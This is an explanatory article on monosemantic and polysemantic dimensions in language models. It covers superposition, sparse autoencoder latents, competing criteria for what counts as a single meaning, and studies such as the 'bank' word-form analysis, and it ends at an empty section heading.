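# Monosemantic dimensions in language models: what the term means and how it is measured

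## Dimensions, activations and shared meanings

A language model turns every piece of text it processes into lists of numbers. Each position in such a list is a *dimension*. A dimension is *monosemantic* if it stands for one concept and *polysemantic* if it stands for several unrelated ones. The distinction matters in interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. If every dimension stood for one concept, researchers could label the dimensions and use the labels to read a model's internal state. Most dimensions of a language model are not monosemantic, so researchers have tried to build representations whose dimensions come closer to one concept each, and they have needed a numerical measure of how close they come.

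Researchers first noticed in image models that a single neuron can respond to several different kinds of input. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on neurons that fire for many types of feature. It credits Olah and colleagues with popularising the idea a year later, when they described a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

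### From tokens to dimensions

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that holds one vector per vocabulary item. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, that vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector they started from, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. The word "bank" enters the model as the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but a few layers later the two vectors differ because attention has added information from the context.

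The value of a dimension on a particular token is its *activation* there. What a dimension can mean depends on where it is in the model. The MLP multiplies the residual-stream vector by a weight matrix to get a new, usually longer vector, then applies a simple function to each entry separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of this new vector are the MLP's *neurons*.

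Because the activation function treats each entry separately, a neuron is a real unit of the computation. A coordinate of the residual stream is much less clearly one, because one could scramble the coordinates, undo the scrambling in the weights that read from them, and get a model that behaves identically. For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for places where something in the architecture makes the axes special. Others use the word more loosely for any dimension of the model itself, which is convenient when contrasting these dimensions with those of a sparse autoencoder.

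### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its job is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. Each dimension of this second network is a *latent*. With the letters changed, the equations that Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give for the encoder and the decoder are these:

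z = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here a is the model's activation vector for one token, with n entries. The encoder subtracts an offset b from a, multiplies the result by a matrix W that has one row per latent, adds a second offset c and applies ReLU. This produces z, a vector of m latent activations, where m is usually much larger than n. Each latent i has a direction dᵢ, a fixed vector with n entries. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds b to get the reconstruction â. If latent 3 has an activation of 2, latent 40 has an activation of 0.5 and all the others are at zero, then â = b + 2d₃ + 0.5d₄₀.

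Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to keep the squared difference between a and â small. The original recipe also penalizes the sum of the latent activations, which drives most latents to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues applied this recipe to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys later designs that enforce sparsity in other ways. For instance, a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values on each token, and a JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent a learned threshold below which its value becomes zero.

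Many papers call latents "features" and often also use the word for the concepts that the model represents. Shi and colleagues avoid this because researchers are trying to establish whether a latent matches anything in the model. The size of an autoencoder doesn't help answer this question, because the designer chooses m in advance. In 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 12 million ever became active. Neither figure is an estimate of how many concepts the model represents.

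### Inspecting a dimension

To find out what a dimension stands for, a researcher usually runs the model over a large body of text, records the dimension's value at every token, and reads the passages where the value is high. Suppose an SAE has a latent number 212 (an invented one), and a sample of its record looks like this, with the token that produced each value in italics:

| Value | Passage |
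|---|---|
| 9.4 | The lessee shall *indemnify* the lessor against all claims |
| 8.8 | The supplier *shall* deliver the goods within thirty days |
| 8.1 | Either party must give *notice* in writing |
| 6.0 | *Whisk* the egg whites until they form stiff peaks |
| 5.2 | The tenant *undertakes* to keep the premises clean |
| 3.7 | *Simmer* for twenty minutes, then season |
| 0.4 | The tenant moved out in *May* |
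| 0 | The *train* to Leeds was late again |

The *activating set* of a dimension is the set of inputs on which its value exceeds a stated threshold. In this sample, the activating set of latent 212 has six passages at a threshold of 1, four from contracts and two from recipes, but only three at a threshold of 7, all from contracts. A researcher who reads only the passages with the highest values would miss the recipes and label the latent "legal text".

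If latent 212 activates on both contracts and recipes, it may stand for two unrelated concepts or for one that covers both, such as text that tells somebody what to do. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, explains the usual check with an image-model neuron that responds to cats and to cars. If the neuron stood for sleekness, other sleek things, such as a snake or a ferret, should activate it too. Researchers who ran experiments like this found that only cats and cars did. The same check for latent 212 would use assembly manuals and drill commands. High values would favour the single concept, and values near zero would favour two.

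*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate an apparently polysemantic neuron may share a word form. A neuron that fires on both senses of "bank" looks like a mixture of finance and geography, but it may be responding only to the word. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and see a meaningful pattern where there is none. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top-activating examples for random directions looked coherent about as often as those for trained neurons. Coherent examples are therefore a reason to investigate a dimension further, but on their own they are weak evidence that it has a single meaning.

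### Superposition

The standard explanation for mixtures such as contracts and recipes is *superposition*. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction (a fixed pattern of values across the dimensions) instead of its own dimension. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the concepts present. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, so with more than n concepts some directions must overlap. When two directions overlap, the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence (or a faint absence) of the other, which researchers call *interference*.

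The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. Let x₁ be 1 when a passage is legal and 0 otherwise, let x₂ do the same for recipes, and let the network keep only the number h = x₁ − x₂. A natural way to recover the two values is to take ReLU(h) for x₁ and ReLU(−h) for x₂:

| x₁ (legal) | x₂ (recipe) | h | x₁ as recovered | x₂ as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
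| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four rows are recovered correctly, but the last is not. No other recovery method could get all four right, because a passage that is both legal and culinary produces the same h as a passage that is neither. More information is lost if the concepts come in degrees. A value of h = 0.5 might come from x₁ = 0.5 with no recipe content, from 0.7 and 0.2, or from 1 and 0.5.

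Whether sharing a dimension is worthwhile depends on how often the two concepts occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for independent concepts that each appear with probability p. Both are present with probability p², and each then contributes a squared error of 1, so the expected total error is 2p². Storing x₁ perfectly and always reporting x₂ as absent gives an expected error of p. Sharing therefore has a lower error whenever p is below one half, and a much lower one for rare concepts. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Sharing then recovers about 99% of the variance in each concept, compared with 75% at p = 0.2.

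This result requires the ReLU. A linear readout, which multiplies h by a constant and adds another constant, can recover at most half the variance of either concept, because half of the variation in h comes from the other concept.

Whether the dimension h looks monosemantic depends on which values count as activations. If only positive values count, the activating set contains legal passages but no recipes, and h looks monosemantic. If large negative values also count, the set contains both legal passages and recipes. Neither set includes passages that combine the two concepts, because h is zero on them.

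Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They generated data in which each concept is a number that is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress the concepts x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is the transpose of the weight matrix W. The loss weighted some concepts more heavily than others.

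With five concepts and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the concepts were. When all five were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. As the concepts became rarer, it represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, like x₁ and x₂ above. When all five were equally important and rarely present, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU at the output, the same network represented only as many concepts as it had dimensions, however rare they were.

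The network in that experiment has no neurons in the strict sense, because its middle layer applies no function to individual entries. In a second version, with ten concepts and five neurons, Elhage and colleagues also added a ReLU to this layer, and the concepts aligned with individual neurons. Many neurons represented one concept each when concepts were common, but represented several as concepts became rare. At intermediate frequencies, the same trained model had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

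These are very small networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this applies to real ones. Some evidence from language models comes from work by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on the Pythia models, as described by Shi and colleagues. Individual neurons in early layers responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, the sum of three such neurons picked out the target almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the study did not try to show that the model represented more concepts than it had neurons, which would settle whether superposition was present.

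### Sharing by accident

In superposition, concepts share dimensions because there are too few for each concept to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that concepts can also share a neuron when there are enough neurons to keep them separate, which they call incidental polysemanticity. A network starts training with random weights, so for each concept some neuron responds slightly more than the others. If training also favours sparse activity, that difference grows until this is the only neuron representing the concept. The same neuron may by chance start with the strongest response to each of two unrelated concepts, and training can then strengthen the overlap. Lecomte and colleagues trace the effect to regularisation (extra terms in the loss that favour certain kinds of weights or activations) and to noise in the neurons.

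Two concepts often start out on the same neuron by chance, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. In a layer of m neurons, the chance for any given pair is 1/m. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, so even a layer of 1,000 neurons, ten times what is needed, should begin with about five collisions. Not all of them last through training. If both concepts push the neuron in the same direction, each interferes with recovering the other, so separating them would reduce the training loss. If they push it in opposite directions, the neuron computes h = x₁ − x₂, as before, and a ReLU at the readout removes the interference as long as the two concepts don't occur together. Concepts that often co-occur should therefore be less likely to end up sharing a neuron in this way.

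Bricken and colleagues found another way for neurons to become polysemantic that is not accidental. They trained models with extremely sparse activity, down to a single active neuron at a time, to prevent superposition. Superposition disappeared, but the neurons still mixed concepts. To explain this, they considered one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise gives equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. They concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model, because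 language models train on this kind of loss.

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real language model. In a recent paper, *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that polysemantic structure in large language models is shared across architectures and training regimes. This counts against pure accident as the main cause, because random starting weights would not put the same unrelated concepts together in separately trained models. Superposition might, since correlations between concepts strongly influenced which ones shared a dimension in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

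### Superposition without polysemantic neurons, and the reverse

Superposition is one candidate explanation for polysemanticity, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. Polysemanticity is an observation about how a single dimension responds, while superposition is a claim about how a whole set of concepts fits into a space. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, likewise treat having more concepts than neurons as one of several causes of polysemanticity.

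Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, even with only two concepts and two neurons. Suppose the first neuron's value is n₁ = 0.71(x₁ + x₂) and the second's is n₂ = 0.71(x₂ − x₁). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. But the concepts lie at right angles, and both can be recovered up to rounding, x₁ as 0.71(n₁ − n₂) and x₂ as 0.71(n₁ + n₂). The passage that was both legal and culinary, which had the same value of h as an empty one, now has the values 1.42 and 0, while the empty one has 0 and 0. The neurons are polysemantic because their axes are turned by 45 degrees relative to the concepts. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe this misalignment as a separate source of polysemantic neurons and mention another possible source, redundancy that noise during training can cause.

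If a layer uses superposition to represent more concepts than it has neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one concept. The rest can still be monosemantic, as several were in the second toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so superposition in a layer does not determine whether a particular neuron is polysemantic. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons in the strict sense and so none that could be polysemantic.

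Whether the accidental collisions count as superposition depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues say that concepts are in superposition when their directions overlap and one method of recovery still works for all of them. Two concepts on opposite ends of one neuron fit this definition, even in a layer with a thousand spare neurons. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as representing more concepts than there are dimensions, so this case would not count.

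The remedy depends on the cause. If the axes are only rotated, a researcher can rotate them back without adding dimensions. If there are more concepts than dimensions, no choice of axes can give every concept its own, so separating them all requires more dimensions than the model has. This is why sparse autoencoders usually have many more latents than there are entries in the vectors they reconstruct.

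Extra dimensions do not guarantee monosemantic latents either. When an SAE is limited to a few active latents per token, training can favor using one latent for two concepts that often appear together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that this co-occurrence produces polysemantic latents, and that the effect depends on how often both concepts are present, whether or not they are positively correlated. Two very common concepts will often coincide by chance, so they are candidates for a shared latent even if they are unrelated.

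## What counts as a monosemantic dimension

A monosemantic dimension is, roughly, one that stands for a single concept. This definition doesn't specify what makes a dimension stand for a concept or how to tell one concept from two. Researchers have answered both questions in several ways, so whether a dimension counts as monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on which answers are used.

"Feature" can mean a latent, a concept, a single neuron, a direction in activation space or a node in a circuit (a part of the network that produces some behaviour). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that each usage brings its own assumptions about what makes a unit interpretable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a distinction from philosophy between a representation's *vehicle*, the part of the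 system that carries information, and its *content*, what the information is about. Monosemanticity concerns the match between a dimension, as a possible vehicle, and a concept, as its possible content.

### Five criteria

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from 2026, identifies five criteria in current research. Here they are as conditions on a single dimension:

| Criterion | A dimension passes if |
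|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | nearly all of its activating set has some one concept in common |
| Concept detection | it activates on nearly all inputs that contain a particular concept, and on hardly any others |
| Short description | a brief phrase in ordinary language is enough to predict its behaviour on new inputs |
| Single causal role | it corresponds to one variable in the model's computation |
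| No useful split | replacing it with several narrower dimensions would not improve the explanation |

Having coherent inputs is an easier standard for a latent to meet than detecting a concept. Suppose a text collection has 1,000 passages about dogs, and a latent activates on 40 of them and on nothing else. Its inputs are coherent, but as a dog detector it misses 96% of cases. Sparse autoencoders can produce latents like this through feature absorption. Zhang and Wang describe this as a latent for a general concept failing to activate on more specific cases because other latents cover them. For example, a dog latent might not activate on poodles because a separate poodle latent does.

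A short description can fit a dimension even when the inputs that activate it are not coherent. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. The short phrase "Socrates or Los Angeles" predicts its activations perfectly, but the passages that activate the latent have no obvious concept in common.

A dimension can pass every test of which inputs activate it and still have no causal effect on the model's output. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations whether or not later layers use them. One of its latents could therefore activate on all legal text and nothing else, yet setting it to zero could leave the output unchanged.

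A latent's effect on the model's output can differ from what its activating inputs suggest, because the encoder's weights determine when it activates and the decoder's weights determine what it adds. In a model of the Pythia family, Zhang and Wang found one latent that activates on "the" and another that activates on possessives such as "their" and "whose". In their sample, the first activated 316 times and the second 57 times, but they activated together only seven times. Even so, adding either latent's direction to the model's activations had very similar effects on its output. Someone who read only the activating passages would have described two different grammatical functions.

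The last criterion can fail when all the others hold. A latent for animals might have coherent inputs, detect animals reliably, fit a one-word description and carry one variable that later layers use. But separate latents for dogs and horses would better explain why the model writes differently about the two animals.

Published definitions differ in whether they consider only the inputs that activate a dimension or also its effect on the output. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) considers only inputs, describing polysemantic neurons as neurons that activate for several unrelated concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a stricter working hypothesis about which latents are interpretable. The latent must activate reliably on a human concept in the input, so a coffee feature that activates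 on coffins would not qualify. Manipulating the latent must also change the corresponding concept in the output.

The stricter standard requires the same concept to describe both what activates a dimension and what the dimension promotes, so it also excludes some dimensions that have coherent inputs and a single causal role. For example, it excludes a dimension that activates after an opening bracket and makes a closing bracket more likely.

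### Which criteria define the term

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that sorting the criteria by purpose removes much of the disagreement. Some criteria provide inconclusive evidence that a dimension is monosemantic, while others describe properties that help people understand it. On this view, only two constitute monosemanticity: the dimension must match one causally relevant variable, and breaking it up must not give a better explanation at the chosen level of detail. Coherent inputs and concept detection then most naturally count as evidence, and a short description counts as an aid to understanding. The position rests on five claims, each of which faces a serious objection.

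The criteria are not equivalent. The examples above support this, but several of them are invented. If the criteria agreed on nearly all real dimensions, researchers could use whichever is easiest to check. The available evidence suggests that disagreement is not rare. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs of latents with similar decoder directions activated at largely separate places in the text. That figure compares activations with directions, and a similar direction doesn't guarantee a similar effect on the output, so how often the criteria disagree is still unclear.

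The passages that activate a dimension are evidence of what it stands for, but not proof. Many concepts fit any finite list of passages, and the model may use the dimension for only one of them, or for none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related warning about earlier studies that recovered syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. It warns that the presence of information in a network does not by itself justify conclusions about the network.

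A philosophical objection is that what a representation is about may depend on its relation to the environment. Williams and colleagues describe this relation as one candidate in the long-running search for what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. A thermometer, for example, shows the temperature even if nobody reads it. If inputs fix a latent's content in the same way, coherent inputs are part of being monosemantic, and the latent's causal role is a separate matter. The usual reply is that representations exist to guide behaviour. Williams and colleagues define them this way, and on their definition a latent that no later layer uses doesn't represent anything.

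Whether a short phrase can describe what a dimension does depends on the language and the reader. But some definitions of monosemanticity refer to readers. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) defines a concept as an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise. By that definition, a dimension that tracks one variable nobody can recognise does not stand for a concept, so it cannot be monosemantic. This is partly a dispute about a word, but researchers wanted monosemantic dimensions because they hoped to read them. If the definition leaves readers out, a dimension could meet both of the supposedly defining criteria and still be unreadable.

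**A monosemantic dimension matches a single causal variable.** This definition is hard to apply because researchers must decide what the variables are. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* argues that all causal analysis presupposes well-defined, separable variables, and that the space of possible definitions is almost incomprehensibly large. For example, Latent 212, which activated on contracts and on recipes, matches one variable if the researcher's list includes "text that tells somebody what to do", but two if the list has only "legal" and "culinary". The post suggests choosing variables that other people can reproduce, stating the assumptions, and looking for results that would refute them. A claim that a dimension has one causal role should therefore name the role.

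A monosemantic dimension is one that cannot be usefully split, but "useful" is hard to define. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only correct level, and the best way to divide up a network may likewise depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs or to understand how it generalises. If that is right, a dimension is monosemantic only relative to a purpose, and the statement "this latent is monosemantic" is incomplete unless it specifies that purpose. The 2026 argument already includes at least part of this idea, since it refers to a chosen level of detail.

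The weakest of these claims seems to be the exclusion of inputs, since it depends on an unsettled theory of content. Even so, a score computed only from what activates a dimension, such as the semantic-consistency score, cannot show whether the model uses that dimension for one purpose. Showing this requires the kind of intervention described under causal and decomposition tests.

### Animals and dogs

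Whether a latent counts as monosemantic depends on the list of concepts used to judge it, even when the model stays the same. Suppose one latent activates on all animals and another only on dogs. If the list contains broad topics (animals, vehicles, food), each latent's inputs fall within one topic, although only the animal latent detects a whole topic. If the list contains species, the dog latent still stands for one concept, but the animal latent stands for many. If the list contains breeds, both stand for many concepts, so neither is monosemantic.

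Zhang and Wang deal with this by defining monosemanticity for a set of concepts fixed in advance, at a stated level of detail. They also point out that the number of latents should suit that level. If there are too few, some concepts have no latent or several share one, and if there are too many, some latents never activate or several represent the same concept. But nobody has the full list of concepts for a real language model, so the right number of latents is unknown.

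Splitting latents more finely can make an explanation worse. In the extreme case, every passage in the training data would have its own latent. Each latent would have perfectly coherent inputs, but together they would explain nothing. The problem appears well before that point. A model could represent dates with 22 latents, 12 for months and 10 for years. An autoencoder with enough spare latents could instead learn one for each combination, such as "March 2019", which takes 120. These narrower latents look more specific, but they conceal that the model represents March the same way in every year. The no-useful-split criterion gives the right result here, but only if someone can say what makes one explanation better than another.

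The choices researchers make when training an autoencoder affect how many latents it has and how fine-grained they are. Researchers call this feature splitting, and many treat it as a defect. Williams and colleagues argue that it is a defect only if there is a single correct set of latents to find.

Human concepts may also be too coarse. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared the units found by a new type of autoencoder with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts divided word meanings into small components called sememes. A few units matched a whole sememe. More often, several units from different layers together represented one sememe, and combinations of units matched the sememes much better than single units did. A latent that matches no concept on a researcher's list may therefore represent part of a concept rather than a mixture of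 concepts.

### Dimensions that seem to mix two concepts

Whether a dimension is monosemantic depends on whether the things it represents have something in common besides the dimension itself. The word "or" in its description doesn't make it polysemantic, since "dog" could be written as "poodle or terrier or spaniel" and so on and still be one concept. A single word can also cover things that have little to do with each other.

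One way to find out is to try more inputs, such as the assembly manuals for latent 212. Another is to look at the dimension's effect. Suppose a dimension activates on full stops and line breaks, which are different symbols but are both often followed by a capital letter. If later layers use the dimension only to make capital letters more likely, it carries one variable, roughly "a new sentence may start here". The latent that activates on Socrates and Los Angeles has no obvious common use of this kind. Later layers would presumably need other dimensions to distinguish the two, so this one would carry part of the information about each.

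Such mixtures are also easy to overlook when the concepts are rare. Zhang and Wang suppose that the Socrates and Los Angeles latent activates on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would then have about a one in ten chance of containing an activation, so a description that mentions only Socrates would usually pass a check on that sample.

A dimension may also seem to mean different things at different values. Latent 212's activations above 7 were all on contracts, but its lower activations were on a mixture of contracts and recipes. Whether that makes it polysemantic depends partly on how the concepts are related. A latent with low values on "warm" and high values on "scalding" could naturally be read as representing one concept, heat, with the value showing the degree. Latent 212 can't be read this way, because recipes and contracts are not different degrees of the same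 thing.

How the model uses low values also matters. A later neuron that computes ReLU(z − 7), where z is the latent's value, would respond to the contracts but not the recipes. A neuron without such a threshold would respond to both. The low values could be harmless interference in the first case and part of the computation in the second, but the activating passages would look the same in both.

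Definitions that require coherence only among large activations don't address whether smaller activations are coherent too. Zhang and Wang start with such a definition, but their test covers the whole range, because a good description of a latent has to put examples with low, medium and high values in the right order.

### The word "bank"

A dimension that activates on "bank" in both senses could be a mixture or a word detector. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, by Ait Hou and Hwa, tries to tell these apart with pairs of sentences that vary in two respects:

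| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (finance) | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (finance) and "lender" | "bank" (finance) and an unrelated word |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have marked the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses, 251 of which also had a usable synonym. They recorded the values of the MLP neurons at the target word in each sentence, then measured how similar the values were within each pair of sentences. If the values depended mainly on meaning, they should be more similar for "bank" and "lender" than for the two senses of "bank".

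They found the opposite in all nine models they tested, which ranged from BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA-2-70B, with 70 billion. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. To express the size of the effect, they divided the difference between those two conditions by the difference between the most similar condition (same word, same meaning) and the least similar (different word, different meaning):

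R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both same − both different)

An R value above 0 means that a shared word produces more similarity than a shared meaning does. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

Some of this is unsurprising, since both senses of "bank" enter the model as the same vector. Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated R for those initial vectors, and argue that the model does more than preserve the similarity, because R is higher in the first layer than at the input. That is true of the models that predict the next token, but in GPT-2 R rises only from 0.71 to 0.74, and it is well below both values in every later layer. In BERT-base and ELECTRA-base, R is lower in the first layer than at the input. The results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, in which the input vector carries the word's identity and the layers gradually, but never completely,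 replace it with the word's meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa next studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each ambiguous word, they took the latents that were active on it and called a latent *sense-blind* if its average values for the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer, 18–32% of active latents were sense-blind in GPT-2 and 19–36% in Pythia-410M. The paper's headline figure, that 18–36% of SAE features blend senses, combines these two ranges. An autoencoder with four times as many latents gave nearly the same results.

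The percentage is a share of the latents active on an ambiguous word, so it doesn't mean that a third of all latents in an autoencoder are mixtures. In layer 8 of GPT-2, for instance, a typical word activated about 19 latents, and about three of those were sense-blind. The figure comes from two small models, although the comparison of neurons included models with up to 70 billion parameters.

A sense-blind latent doesn't necessarily detect the word itself. A latent that activates on all nouns would have similar values for both senses of "bank", but that wouldn't make it a mixture of finance and rivers. The paper's leading example, a GPT-2 latent, was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and activated on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but a latent that activates on nearly half of all inputs can't identify any particular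 word. It may respond to something very general.

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested filtering out the effect of word form and found modest gains. A classifier that told a word's senses apart using only the quarter of GPT-2's neurons most selective for sense was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 88.3% using all neurons and 83.6% using sense-blind neurons. In a second test, they changed what a model predicts for one sense of a word and measured how well the edit left the other sense unchanged. Editing only sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. Both tests used the model's own neurons, so neither shows that removing sense-blind latents would improve an autoencoder.

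The researchers also removed directions associated with word form from GPT-2's activations. Removing 20 reduced the gap between the two key conditions from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. But when they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, only 6.5% of the neurons it had flagged in layer 6 of GPT-2 changed category, and about 10% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound. Taken at face value, it means word form doesn't explain most of the flagged neurons.

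A latent that responded to the word "bank" in every sense, and to nothing else, would have coherent inputs and an excellent short description. It would also detect a concept, if a word counts as one. Ait Hou and Hwa describe such latents as monosemantic for a word form but not for a concept, which restricts concepts to meanings. That restriction is unnecessary for someone studying how a model processes tokens, who would gain nothing by splitting the latent by sense. But someone who wants to edit what the model has learned about financial banks without affecting riverbanks would need the two meanings to be separate.

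### Sparsity, selectivity and disentanglement

Monosemanticity often appears alongside three other properties, and sparse autoencoders are supposed to help with all of them. They are easy to confuse.

*Sparsity* can mean that few dimensions are active on each input, or that a given dimension is active on few inputs. Sparsity in either sense doesn't guarantee that a dimension has a single meaning. The Socrates and Los Angeles latent would be extremely sparse, and the networks that Bricken and colleagues trained with only one active neuron at a time still mixed concepts. A dimension with a single meaning also need not be sparse. For example, a dimension for English text would be active almost constantly in a model that reads mostly English. Zhang and Wang likewise note that every latent could match exactly one concept while thousands were active on a single input, which would be correct but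 useless to a human reader.

*Selectivity* is a comparison between responses. A neuron that responds ten times more strongly to finance than to rivers is selective between those two, but it may respond as strongly to a hundred other topics as it does to finance. When researchers build the data themselves, they can compare a neuron's responses to every concept in it. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) does this by presenting each known concept alone and dividing a neuron's strongest response by the sum of all its positive responses. It calls the neuron monosemantic if the result is above 0.999. However, the dimension h = x₁ − x₂, which is positive for legal text and negative for recipes, would score almost exactly 1 because the sum ignores negative values. Ignoring them is sensible for neurons whose negative values mean "inactive", but not for a dimension that uses both signs.

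*Disentanglement* is a property of a whole representation. It usually means that separate factors in the data, such as a text's topic and language, vary along separate dimensions. A single dimension can be monosemantic even when the others are mixed, and several monosemantic dimensions can stand for the same concept. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* describes monosemantic neurons as matching their input features one to one, which rules out duplicates. Zhang and Wang treat the absence of duplicates as a separate requirement, which seems clearer because a duplicate does not give the original dimension a second meaning.

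A weaker requirement is that the units of a representation be distinguishable, so that an activation vector could not have come from some other combination of them. Hu and colleagues prove a condition for this. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, measured in a way that takes account of the model's actual activations. If at most K directions are active at once, they remain distinguishable as long as

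μ < 1/(2K − 1)

The overlap between directions must stay below one third when two are active, and below 1/19, or about 0.05, when ten are active. Directions can overlap more when fewer are active together, so sparsity helps, but it isn't enough. On Gemma and Qwen language models, autoencoders that kept 50 latents active per token scored between 39 and 54 out of 100 for how nearly they met the condition, while the design that Hu and colleagues propose scored above 98.

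They call distinguishability a prerequisite for monosemanticity, and found that units that were easier to distinguish also tended to have clearer meanings. But distinguishability doesn't depend on what the units mean. A latent for "contracts or recipes" and one for "Socrates or Los Angeles" could be at right angles even though each mixes two unrelated concepts.

### Is "a single meaning" a clear idea?

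All five criteria work only if meanings can sensibly be counted, which some interpretability researchers doubt. People can divide and combine concepts almost without limit, even those that look like ready-made units, such as dogs or Arabic text, and there may be no natural list of simple concepts for a model to contain. On this view, choosing a level of detail makes "one concept" usable but not precise.

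The doubt is most damaging to what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. This view holds that everything a model computes can be described using directions in its activation space, each with a meaning a person could understand in isolation. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of latents would completely describe the model. Researchers have good evidence that models represent many things as directions, but neither this evidence nor superposition implies that each direction has a simple meaning of its own.

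A dimension in a language model could have a single causal role even if the passages that activate it share no recognizable pattern. A computer program that repeats an operation ten times keeps a counter, which has an exact role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A dimension like that would pass the single-causal-role criterion, but a researcher who looked only at activating passages might well record it as polysemantic. A dimension's role could also vary with context. Its strongest activations might all be on one narrow topic, while in an ordinary sentence later layers use it only to tell whether a noun is plural.

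These are mostly arguments about what is possible, and they don't show how common such dimensions are. We can also still compare dimensions by how many meanings they have. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues found, which activates on four unrelated kinds of text, has more meanings than a latent that activates only on Arabic, on any reasonable way of counting, even if nobody can say exactly how many meanings either has.

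## Why single dimensions are compared between models

Most standard measures of how similar two representations are can't show whether one model's dimensions have clearer meanings than another's. They treat each representation as a whole and give the same result however a model divides its concepts among its dimensions. Some training objectives are also unaffected by this division, and the mathematics is simplest for them.

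### What rotation leaves unchanged

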